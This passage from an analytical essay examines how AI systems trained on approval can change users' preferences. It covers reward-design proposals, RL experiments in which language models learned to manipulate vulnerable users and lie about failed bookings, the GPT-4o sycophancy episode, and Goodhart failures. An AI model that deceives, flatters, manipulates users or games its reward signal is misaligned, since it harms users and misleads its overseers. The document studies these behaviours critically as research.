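It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system can end up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session, even though it appears to plan only one step ahead. This happens if it keeps retraining its predictions on the results of its own choices and the predictions are accurate enough.

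### Eight rules for choosing preferences

In the table, $r_t(\theta)$ is the rating the person would give step $t$ if she were in cognitive state $\theta$. Her actual cognitive state at step $t$ is $\theta_t$, and her final state is $\theta_H$.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | It rewards making her easier to please |
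| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People often judge better in hindsight | It ignores any objections she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | New preferences earn no credit | It can hold her to old preferences, or change her as a means to satisfying them |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | Her preferences can develop as they would have without the system | It gives no credit for helping her do better than that, and can still reward changing her |
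| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, but only with policies that don't influence her | It rules out influence completely | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$, one step at a time | The system can't plan to change later ratings | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | It uses the right preferences, if someone can identify them | Someone has to choose them, and satisfying them can still involve changing her |
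| ParetoUD | No single sum (see below) | No version of her does worse than under inaction | One version of her can veto a policy that all the others want |

In the case of Faith's pill, real-time reward resembles counting all her desires while she has them, and initial reward resembles counting only what she wants when she chooses. Privileged reward covers proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, and chatbots trained on human comparisons of finished answers come closest to final reward.

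Real-time reward can also select a plan that every version of the person thinks is worse than doing nothing. Suppose a woman rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after the system has influenced her, she rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, the best plan is to influence her twice and then do nothing, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for doing nothing throughout. But her original self would rate that plan at 5, against 15 for inaction, and her changed self would rate it at 65, against 75. The plan scores higher only because it moves her to a state in which she gives higher ratings. Adding up the ratings assumes that a point from one version of her is equal to a point from the other, which is hard to justify.

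ParetoUD avoids such comparisons. It first keeps only the *unambiguously desirable* (UD) policies, those the person would rate at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. It then discards any policy if the person would rate another of these policies higher in at least one of those states and lower in none.

ParetoUD does sometimes recommend influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD then recommends encouraging either career. Inaction always passes the first stage of ParetoUD, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, so *Constructive Alignment* is mistaken when it says that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD.

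The problem with ParetoUD is that it gives a veto to cognitive states that only the system could produce. Because the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob can veto its policies even if the system never creates him. A system that can change someone in more ways therefore faces more vetoes.

### Keeping to the preferences a person started with

Initial reward, the most natural repair, can still give a system an incentive to influence people, even though the system seems to have nothing to gain from new preferences that don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

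Derek initially rates being a poet highly, so an assistant that maximizes initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there. His new dislike of poetry doesn't increase the assistant's reward, but it comes with the outcome he initially wanted. The assistant therefore has an influence incentive, even though its influence moves Derek away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Once he is a poet, he rates his life at −10 per step, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. If we lowered the poet's ratings further, we could make maximizing initial reward as bad as we like by the standard of real-time reward.

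Derek wants his ambition fulfilled even if he later stops having it. If he wanted it fulfilled only while he still had it, the model couldn't represent that condition directly, because $R_\theta$ depends on actions and states of the world but not on Derek's later preferences.

Bob illustrates the opposite problem, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. Under initial reward, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it will show him more and bring him back, because only his recorded preferences count. Asking him again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

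Carroll and colleagues also describe both kinds of failure in an adapted version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a robot and a human make soup together. The human can put onions in the pot or deliver finished soups on plates, and doing either job makes her like that job more. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions gets to do what she likes more often.

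Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she comes to like handling onions. Under initial reward, if she started out liking only plates, the robot has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would raise the team's score. One onion would make her like both jobs equally, and she might then choose to deliver fewer plates.

### Taking away the benefit of changing someone

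Other researchers have tried to arrange a system's planning or learning so that it gains nothing from changing people's preferences. Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed a system that always plans with the *current* reward function. At step $t$, it chooses the action that begins the best plan by the person's present ratings,

$$\max \sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r_k(\theta_t),$$

and plans afresh at the next step with whatever ratings she has by then. Changing her never raises the sum, because the sum uses today's ratings throughout. The system also plans as if it will go on using them, so it doesn't try to stop her from changing her mind later.

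This is better than initial reward in some ways. If Bob loses interest in conspiracy theories, the system stops showing them to him, and once Derek is an unhappy poet, it no longer pushes him to write. But it still pushes him into poetry in the first place, because at that point he wants to be a poet.

Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors start from a causal diagram. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory affects his rating in two ways. He reacts to the content, and the content changes the preferences on which he bases his rating. A *path-specific objective* gives the system credit for the first effect but not the second. One way to do this is to use the ratings Bob would have given if the system had done nothing, as natural-shifts reward does. Conspiracy theories then score −100 at every step, however much he has come to like them.

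This removes any reason to make Bob a conspiracy theorist to get higher ratings from him later, but it gives the system no reason to avoid doing so by accident. Carroll and colleagues point out that the approach relies on accidental changes being fairly harmless. Farquhar and co-authors call this condition *stability*, and it didn't hold in their own simulation of a recommender.

The two proposals also use a narrower idea of an incentive than Carroll and colleagues do. Everitt and co-authors ask, roughly, whether the system could get a different score if it could set the person's preferences directly. By that test, an assistant that maximizes Derek's initial ratings has no incentive to make him hate poetry, even though he ends up hating it, because his new feelings don't enter its score. The narrower idea helps an engineer work out what a system has a reason to aim at, while the broader one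 is more useful for predicting what will happen to Derek.

Stuart Armstrong and co-authors studied systems that learn their reward function while they act. A learning process is *riggable* if the system's behaviour can change how likely it is, on average, to end up with each reward function. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it learns depends on facts that the system can discover but not alter.

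Suppose an assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to want to learn Portuguese or to want free evenings. If it asks her only after bad lessons, she will say "free evenings" nine times out of ten, so it has rigged the answer. If it instead reversed whatever she wanted, the odds would stay even, so it would have influenced her without rigging the answer. But if the odds started at 80 to 20, reversing her wishes would make them 20 to 80, which is rigging. This suggests why, as Armstrong and co-authors proved, a process that has to be unriggable in a large enough range of environments is equivalent on average to one that can't be influenced.

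They also found that a riggable process can lead a system to choose a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it is considering. The woman whose ratings became more generous illustrates the same kind of failure. An uninfluenceable process prevents this, but someone still has to specify which facts determine the reward function. The assistant can't alter what Ana wanted on the day she installed it. But if that determines the reward function, the assistant is maximizing initial reward, and what happened to Derek could happen to her.

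### How far the examples generalize

The eight rules cover a good range of proposals, but Carroll and colleagues don't prove that every possible rule must fail. Their examples are small, and they chose the ratings by hand. An example with two actions and two cognitive states is enough to prove that a rule can go wrong, but it can't show how often that would happen with real people.

The evidence of excessive caution comes from the same examples. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the unwanted influence for Bob, Derek and the clickbait feed, but they do so by always choosing inaction. Privileged reward can also get all three right, but only if the designer already knows which preferences to use.

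Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of them. The ratings are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana but that the system shouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If they are right, no rule that looks only at the mathematical structure can give the correct answer in both cases.

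The argument depends on what the model leaves out. If it included the fact that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana had signed up for a trainer, the two cases would no longer be the same. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could record everything relevant in every situation a general-purpose assistant might face. That seems right, and it supports the conclusion that a rule about whose ratings count isn't enough, and that a designer also needs to consider how the system changes people.

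The model makes this harder by combining beliefs and tastes in a single cognitive state. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* distinguishes people who want something different because they have learned new facts from people whose basic wants have changed. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but current methods of learning preferences don't separate the two. If a system tells Bob that a rumour is false and this changes his ratings, it has influenced him by their definition. Constrained real-time reward would forbid the system from telling him, unless he would have found out anyway.

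The definition must also specify what counts as the system doing nothing, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If showing clickbait counted as inaction instead, inaction would leave readers disillusioned, and a system that kept their trust by showing them news would count as influencing them.

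Even a clear baseline may be a bad one. If a system had left Vasanti's preferences as they would otherwise have been, she might have gone on thinking that she had to put up with her husband's abuse. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline isn't good enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

One simplification strengthens Carroll and colleagues' conclusion. They assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and exactly how each action would change them. Real designers would have to estimate these, but choosing which preferences to count is difficult even for a designer who knows them, so the difficulty doesn't come from lack of information.

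### Allowing some influence

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from 2026, replies that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It sketches a system that tries to improve a person's well-being within several constraints. The most relevant one compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a chosen baseline policy $\pi_0$, and measures how far apart the person's average preferences would be under the two:

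$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time, and $B$ limits the total over the whole period.

As written, the constraint misses some large changes. Suppose an undecided voter is at 0 and committed supporters of two parties are at −1 and +1. A feed that turns the voter into a committed supporter of one party or the other, with equal probability, leaves the average at 0, so it uses none of the budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares all the probabilities, not only the averages.

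Another constraint requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, doesn't reject what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, since a system that has changed her preferences may also have secured her approval. *Constructive Alignment* would therefore have to rely on its other constraints, including one against making her beliefs less accurate, to prevent the system from gaining that approval through manipulation.

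The choice of baseline in *Constructive Alignment* is more promising. In education, for example, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the system with a human tutor rather than with inaction. A good tutor would probably make Ana fonder of Portuguese, so her assistant could do the same without using much of its budget, but talking her out of learning the language would use a lot. However, someone has to decide what counts as a good tutor and how far the assistant may depart from that tutor's effect. If the assistant can persuade Ana that a good tutor would have told her to give up, she can't be the only one to decide.

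## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's approval

Carroll and colleagues' examples don't show how often training on approval leads real systems to influence people, or how it affects their users.

A system can win more approval in three ways. Suppose a developer trains Ana's assistant on her thumbs-up ratings. The assistant could praise her Portuguese, because she already enjoys praise. It could convince her that she is nearly fluent when she isn't, which changes what she believes. Or it could get her to stop caring about Portuguese, which changes what she wants. All three can raise her satisfaction, but evidence that chatbots flatter or mislead people doesn't show that they also change what people want.

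### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win thumbs-up ratings. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

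| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
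| Advice on a risky choice | The good experience that followed the harmful choice | To leave out the risks, so that the user would make that choice |

In the therapy and politics settings, the model catered to attitudes the users already had. When it lied about a booking, it gave the user a false belief. Steering a user away from a trip is the closest match to what Ana's assistant did, because the model couldn't deliver what the user wanted and tried to make the user want it less. But these users were language models following instructions, so we can't learn from the experiment how easily a real person's wants would change.

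At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they reduced the share of users who rewarded such answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by clues in the users' descriptions of themselves, even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

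An example with invented scores shows why 2% is enough. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users give 1 point for harmful encouragement and 0 for good advice, while other users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards averages 1. This strategy gains only 0.02 over giving everyone good advice, but it does so without lowering other users' scores, so an optimizer will adopt it if it finds it.

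One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety-training examples into the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests), so the model looked safer than it was.

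The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could be used for training. Vetoes often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, they stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking. That may be harder to correct than the lie, because a traveller with no ticket finds out at the airport, while nothing later alerts a user who has lost interest in the trip.

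These results depend on feedback that Williams and colleagues designed to be exploitable. They argue that at least a small minority of real users give such feedback, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training taught models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment also had only one or two exchanges. When they optimized over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the slow influence that, according to Carroll and colleagues' theorem, far-sighted systems have an incentive to use.

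### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that gave this kind of feedback a larger role. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

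OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

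Adding a signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same, because the result depends on their relative weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. Training favours the flattering answer once user ratings get more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43%.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which ran it on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These mostly measure approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well. Some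 expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode still shows that a developer can train and test a model partly on approval and miss a serious fault in how the model wins that approval. OpenAI doesn't report measuring whether users' beliefs or wants changed.

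OpenAI caught the problem within days, partly from user feedback. This gives some support to the argument that people's attitudes let developers correct a bad system. But the change was sudden and easy to see, and most users had little time to get used to it.

### Signs of influence in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for gradual and less visible influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Accuracy is an objective standard, while the other two depend on her attitudes.

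It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, or whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. One version of Claude removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

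| Type of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | Claude tells a user whether her partner is a bad person, and she accepts it | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | Claude writes a message to a user's ex-partner, and he sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

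In the last row, the signs are slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers also looked for them in conversations they had rated moderate. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Most of this involves beliefs or actions. Value-judgement distortion comes closest to a change in what people want, but the category consists mostly of people asking Claude for moral verdicts, often about someone else. A woman who accepts that her boyfriend is manipulative may change what she believes about him but still want the same things from a relationship.

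The method is also unlikely to detect cases where an AI system has completely changed what someone wants. It relies on people recognizing, within the same conversation, that they acted against their values, and someone whose wants have changed has no reason to express regret. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may not notice a distortion for years, and they don't treat the lack of detected cases as evidence that there are none.

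The researchers also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

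The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often identified distorted actions and value judgements by the regret that users expressed, and people who express regret are likely to give low ratings. It therefore doesn't establish that people approve at first and change their minds once they have acted on the advice. The result for false beliefs is more informative, and suggests that ratings can stay high after someone has been misled, even if she has acted on the mistake.

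Higher ratings don't necessarily lead to a model that behaves worse. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. They kept the answer that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers optimizes harder for the reward model, but it barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The model that graded the answers was noisy, so it might have missed a small effect. Still, raw thumbs ratings favour disempowering exchanges, while this reward model neither favoured nor penalized them.

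The study covers one company's product, looks at each conversation separately, and doesn't compare users with similar people who didn't use Claude. Anthropic points out that the users in these conversations usually asked for verdicts and scripts, and that Claude went along with them instead of pushing them in a particular direction. Much of what the study found therefore looks more like pleasing people than manipulating them, though a user who asks for a verdict can still end up with a false belief.

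### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences that already existed between them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

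The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse what the person did and another to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

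The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. In one of these, researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement of the conflict just as much.

This is good evidence that sycophantic advice can change people's beliefs, but weaker evidence that it can change what they want. Someone who comes to think she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologize, so her plans can change even if she cares about the friendship as much as ever.

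The study also had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The two studies didn't measure quite the same things, but the result suggests that part of the earlier effect may have come from the chatbot that disapproved.

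Other persuasion experiments support the conclusion that conversations with AI can change beliefs, for better or worse. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. Political views often combine factual beliefs with views about what matters, so what people wanted may have changed too, but we can't tell from the shift alone.

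People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither this trial nor another by Kirk and colleagues found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. People can follow advice without changing their goals, just as a patient who changes her pills on a doctor's advice still wants to be well.

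Newer models may be less sycophantic than the ones in these experiments. The 11 models are at least a year old, since Cheng's team had already reported testing them in a 2025 preprint. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but gives no figures. In its sample of rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. We can't tell from either claim how much current models flatter their users, and both can be true, since people may have started to discuss more personal matters, or different people may have started giving ratings.

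### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

The best evidence on people's wants comes from a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers used the same version of GPT-4o for all three chatbots and varied how each responded to the user's views.

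Each week, people rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70). The two groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people or in how well understood they felt by them.

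Where people want to go for advice is at least a preference, and it differed between the groups. But each person rated the chatbot they had used, so one group may have been keener to return because its chatbot was more appealing, even if both groups had the same preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues found that much of the difference was associated with feeling understood by the chatbot, which fits this explanation. To show that people's preferences had changed, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups about the same chatbot.

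The drop in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, because it concerns friends and family, whom the researchers didn't change. People may have begun to expect more understanding from others, much as Elster's industrial workers came to want more than their parents had. Or they may have wanted no more understanding than before, but noticed for the first time how little they got. The difference was small, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lasted after people stopped using the chatbot.

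People can start to like flattery in less than three weeks. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

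Evidence of AI systems changing what people want may be scarce because systems can win approval at once by agreeing with people, so training on short conversations does little to reinforce slower methods. The lack of evidence is therefore not very reassuring about future systems that plan over months, or about systems whose developers have blocked the easier method. In the booking simulation, the model relied more on talking users out of their trips after the veto stopped it from lying.

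### A study of whether systems change what people want

Appealing to people's existing attitudes is the best supported of the three effects, because it appears in simulated training, in a commercial product and in people's choices between chatbots. Experiments also clearly show that conversations with AI can change people's beliefs, but the researchers chose how the chatbots would behave, so the behaviour didn't come from training on approval. There is little evidence that deployed systems change what people want, and none of these studies shows that training on approval taught a system to do so.

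A better study would randomly assign people to one of two versions of an assistant, one trained on users' approval and the other on something else, such as the accuracy of its answers, but otherwise identical. It would run for months and deal with goals that people can safely change their minds about, such as learning a language or taking up running. Before it began, participants would record their goals, how much they wanted to achieve them, and whether they wanted to achieve them even if they later lost interest.

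At the end, the researchers would have to rule out other explanations for any difference between the groups. They would give everyone the same accurate information about their progress and options, so that a difference in beliefs wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in wants. Both groups would then make the same real choices, for example between a free language course and a gift card. The researchers would repeat the test a few weeks after taking the assistants away, to see whether any difference was more than a passing habit. They would also compare the whole spread of answers in each group, not only the averages.

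The study would have to be fairly large. Researchers often describe an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by a measure of how much individuals vary, and call the result $d$. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found on advice-seeking and social satisfaction had a $d$ of about 0.2, which requires about 390 people in each group. An effect half as large would require almost 1,600.

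If the group with the approval-trained assistant ended up wanting different things, that would show that the assistant had changed them, but not that the change had helped it win approval. To test that, the researchers could check during training whether the assistant's influence on people's wants grew as its ratings did, and whether that influence disappeared when they scored the assistant by what people had wanted at the start. They could also show participants the goals those participants had recorded before the study and ask what they thought of the change. The answers would be useful, but some might be influenced by months of talking to an assistant that gained from the participants' approval.

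## Why a measure of welfare fails when it is optimized

A developer who doesn't want to train an assistant on approval could score it on people's welfare instead. This requires an *index*, a formula that combines measurements of health, knowledge, friendship and so on into one number. An index that describes people's lives fairly well can still fail once a system optimizes it, as Goodhart's law predicts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

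### Four kinds of failure

*Regressional* failure comes from random error. Suppose a system tries a hundred health programmes and expands the one whose participants report the best health. Part of that programme's lead is probably real, but part is luck, because choosing the highest score also favours errors that raise scores. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

An index can also work well for the lives people have lived so far but fail for lives unlike those, which is *extremal* failure. People who sleep eight hours tend to be healthier than people who sleep five, so an index might award points for every extra hour. A system that pushed the score high enough would keep people in bed for fourteen hours. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, since it appears only when the system optimizes harder.

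*Causal* failure occurs when the index and the goal are correlated, but raising the index does not advance the goal. Children in homes with many books tend to read better, partly because parents who love reading both buy books and read to their children. If the number of books at home were the index of reading ability, a system could raise it by delivering books to every home without improving anyone's reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests a similar cause for long chatbot answers that score well without being more helpful. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a reward model may learn to reward length.

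In *adversarial* failure, someone with other goals exploits the index. If a city funds care homes by their residents' average welfare, a home can raise its average by turning away the frailest applicants. An AI system can also exploit a measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

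A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional kind isn't what the original law was about. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. In the regressional case, the index stays exactly as accurate as before, which makes this kind much less dangerous than the other three.

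### How much of a high score is real

Suppose a system chooses among many possible plans. Write $V$ for a plan's true welfare and $X$ for the error in the index, so that the plan scores $V + X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then the expected true welfare of a plan that scores $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

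where $\mu$ is the average welfare of all plans and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances. When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If the average plan scores 50 and the best one scores 80, the best one's true welfare is probably about 65. Half of the measured excess is real.

A plan that scored 90 would be better still, with an expected welfare of 70. So the developer should expect welfare to fall short of the score, but has no reason to stop optimizing. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the error.

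The calculation relies on very large errors being extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, which are large much more often than normally distributed errors are. In the following invented example, true welfare has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The index is exactly right for 999 plans in every 1,000 and 100 points too high for the other one. The system picks at random from the plans that score above a threshold.

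| Bar | Faulty scores among the plans above it | Average true welfare | Average if no scores were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| 70 | 4% | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| 80 | 43% | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| 90 | 97% | 51.3 | 92.3 |

Raising the minimum score from 60 to 70 helps, but at 90 the system does hardly better than picking a plan at random. Only about one plan in 30,000 is truly that good, while one in 1,000 has a faulty score, so almost every score above 90 is faulty.

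In this example, a bar above 150 would start to favour good plans again, because every fault is the same size. With truly heavy-tailed errors there are always larger faults. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of welfare, and its tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than that of welfare, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Selecting for extreme scores then gains no welfare and can even reduce it. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than welfare has, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower welfare.

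By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that expected welfare keeps rising as the bar goes up if the error has a light enough tail and welfare has no upper limit. They tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing a reward model too hard makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors aren't independent of quality. They describe an index that is exact for very good and very bad outcomes and noisy for middling ones. If the noise is large enough, most of the highest scores go to middling outcomes with large positive errors, so expected welfare soon stops rising, even though the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of welfare.

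### Leaving out one good

An index with no random error can still fail if it leaves something out. Suppose an assistant divides a woman's 12 free hours a week among exercise, study and friends. Her welfare is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so each extra hour on one activity adds less than the hour before. The index counts exercise and study but not friends.

| Hours of exercise, study, friends | Index | True welfare |
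|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the index and her welfare rise together, so a developer who checked early would be reassured. After the second row, the index keeps rising while her welfare falls, and most of the damage comes at the very end. The assistant will take away her last six minutes a week with friends because doing so raises the index by 0.02, even though it lowers her welfare by 0.30.

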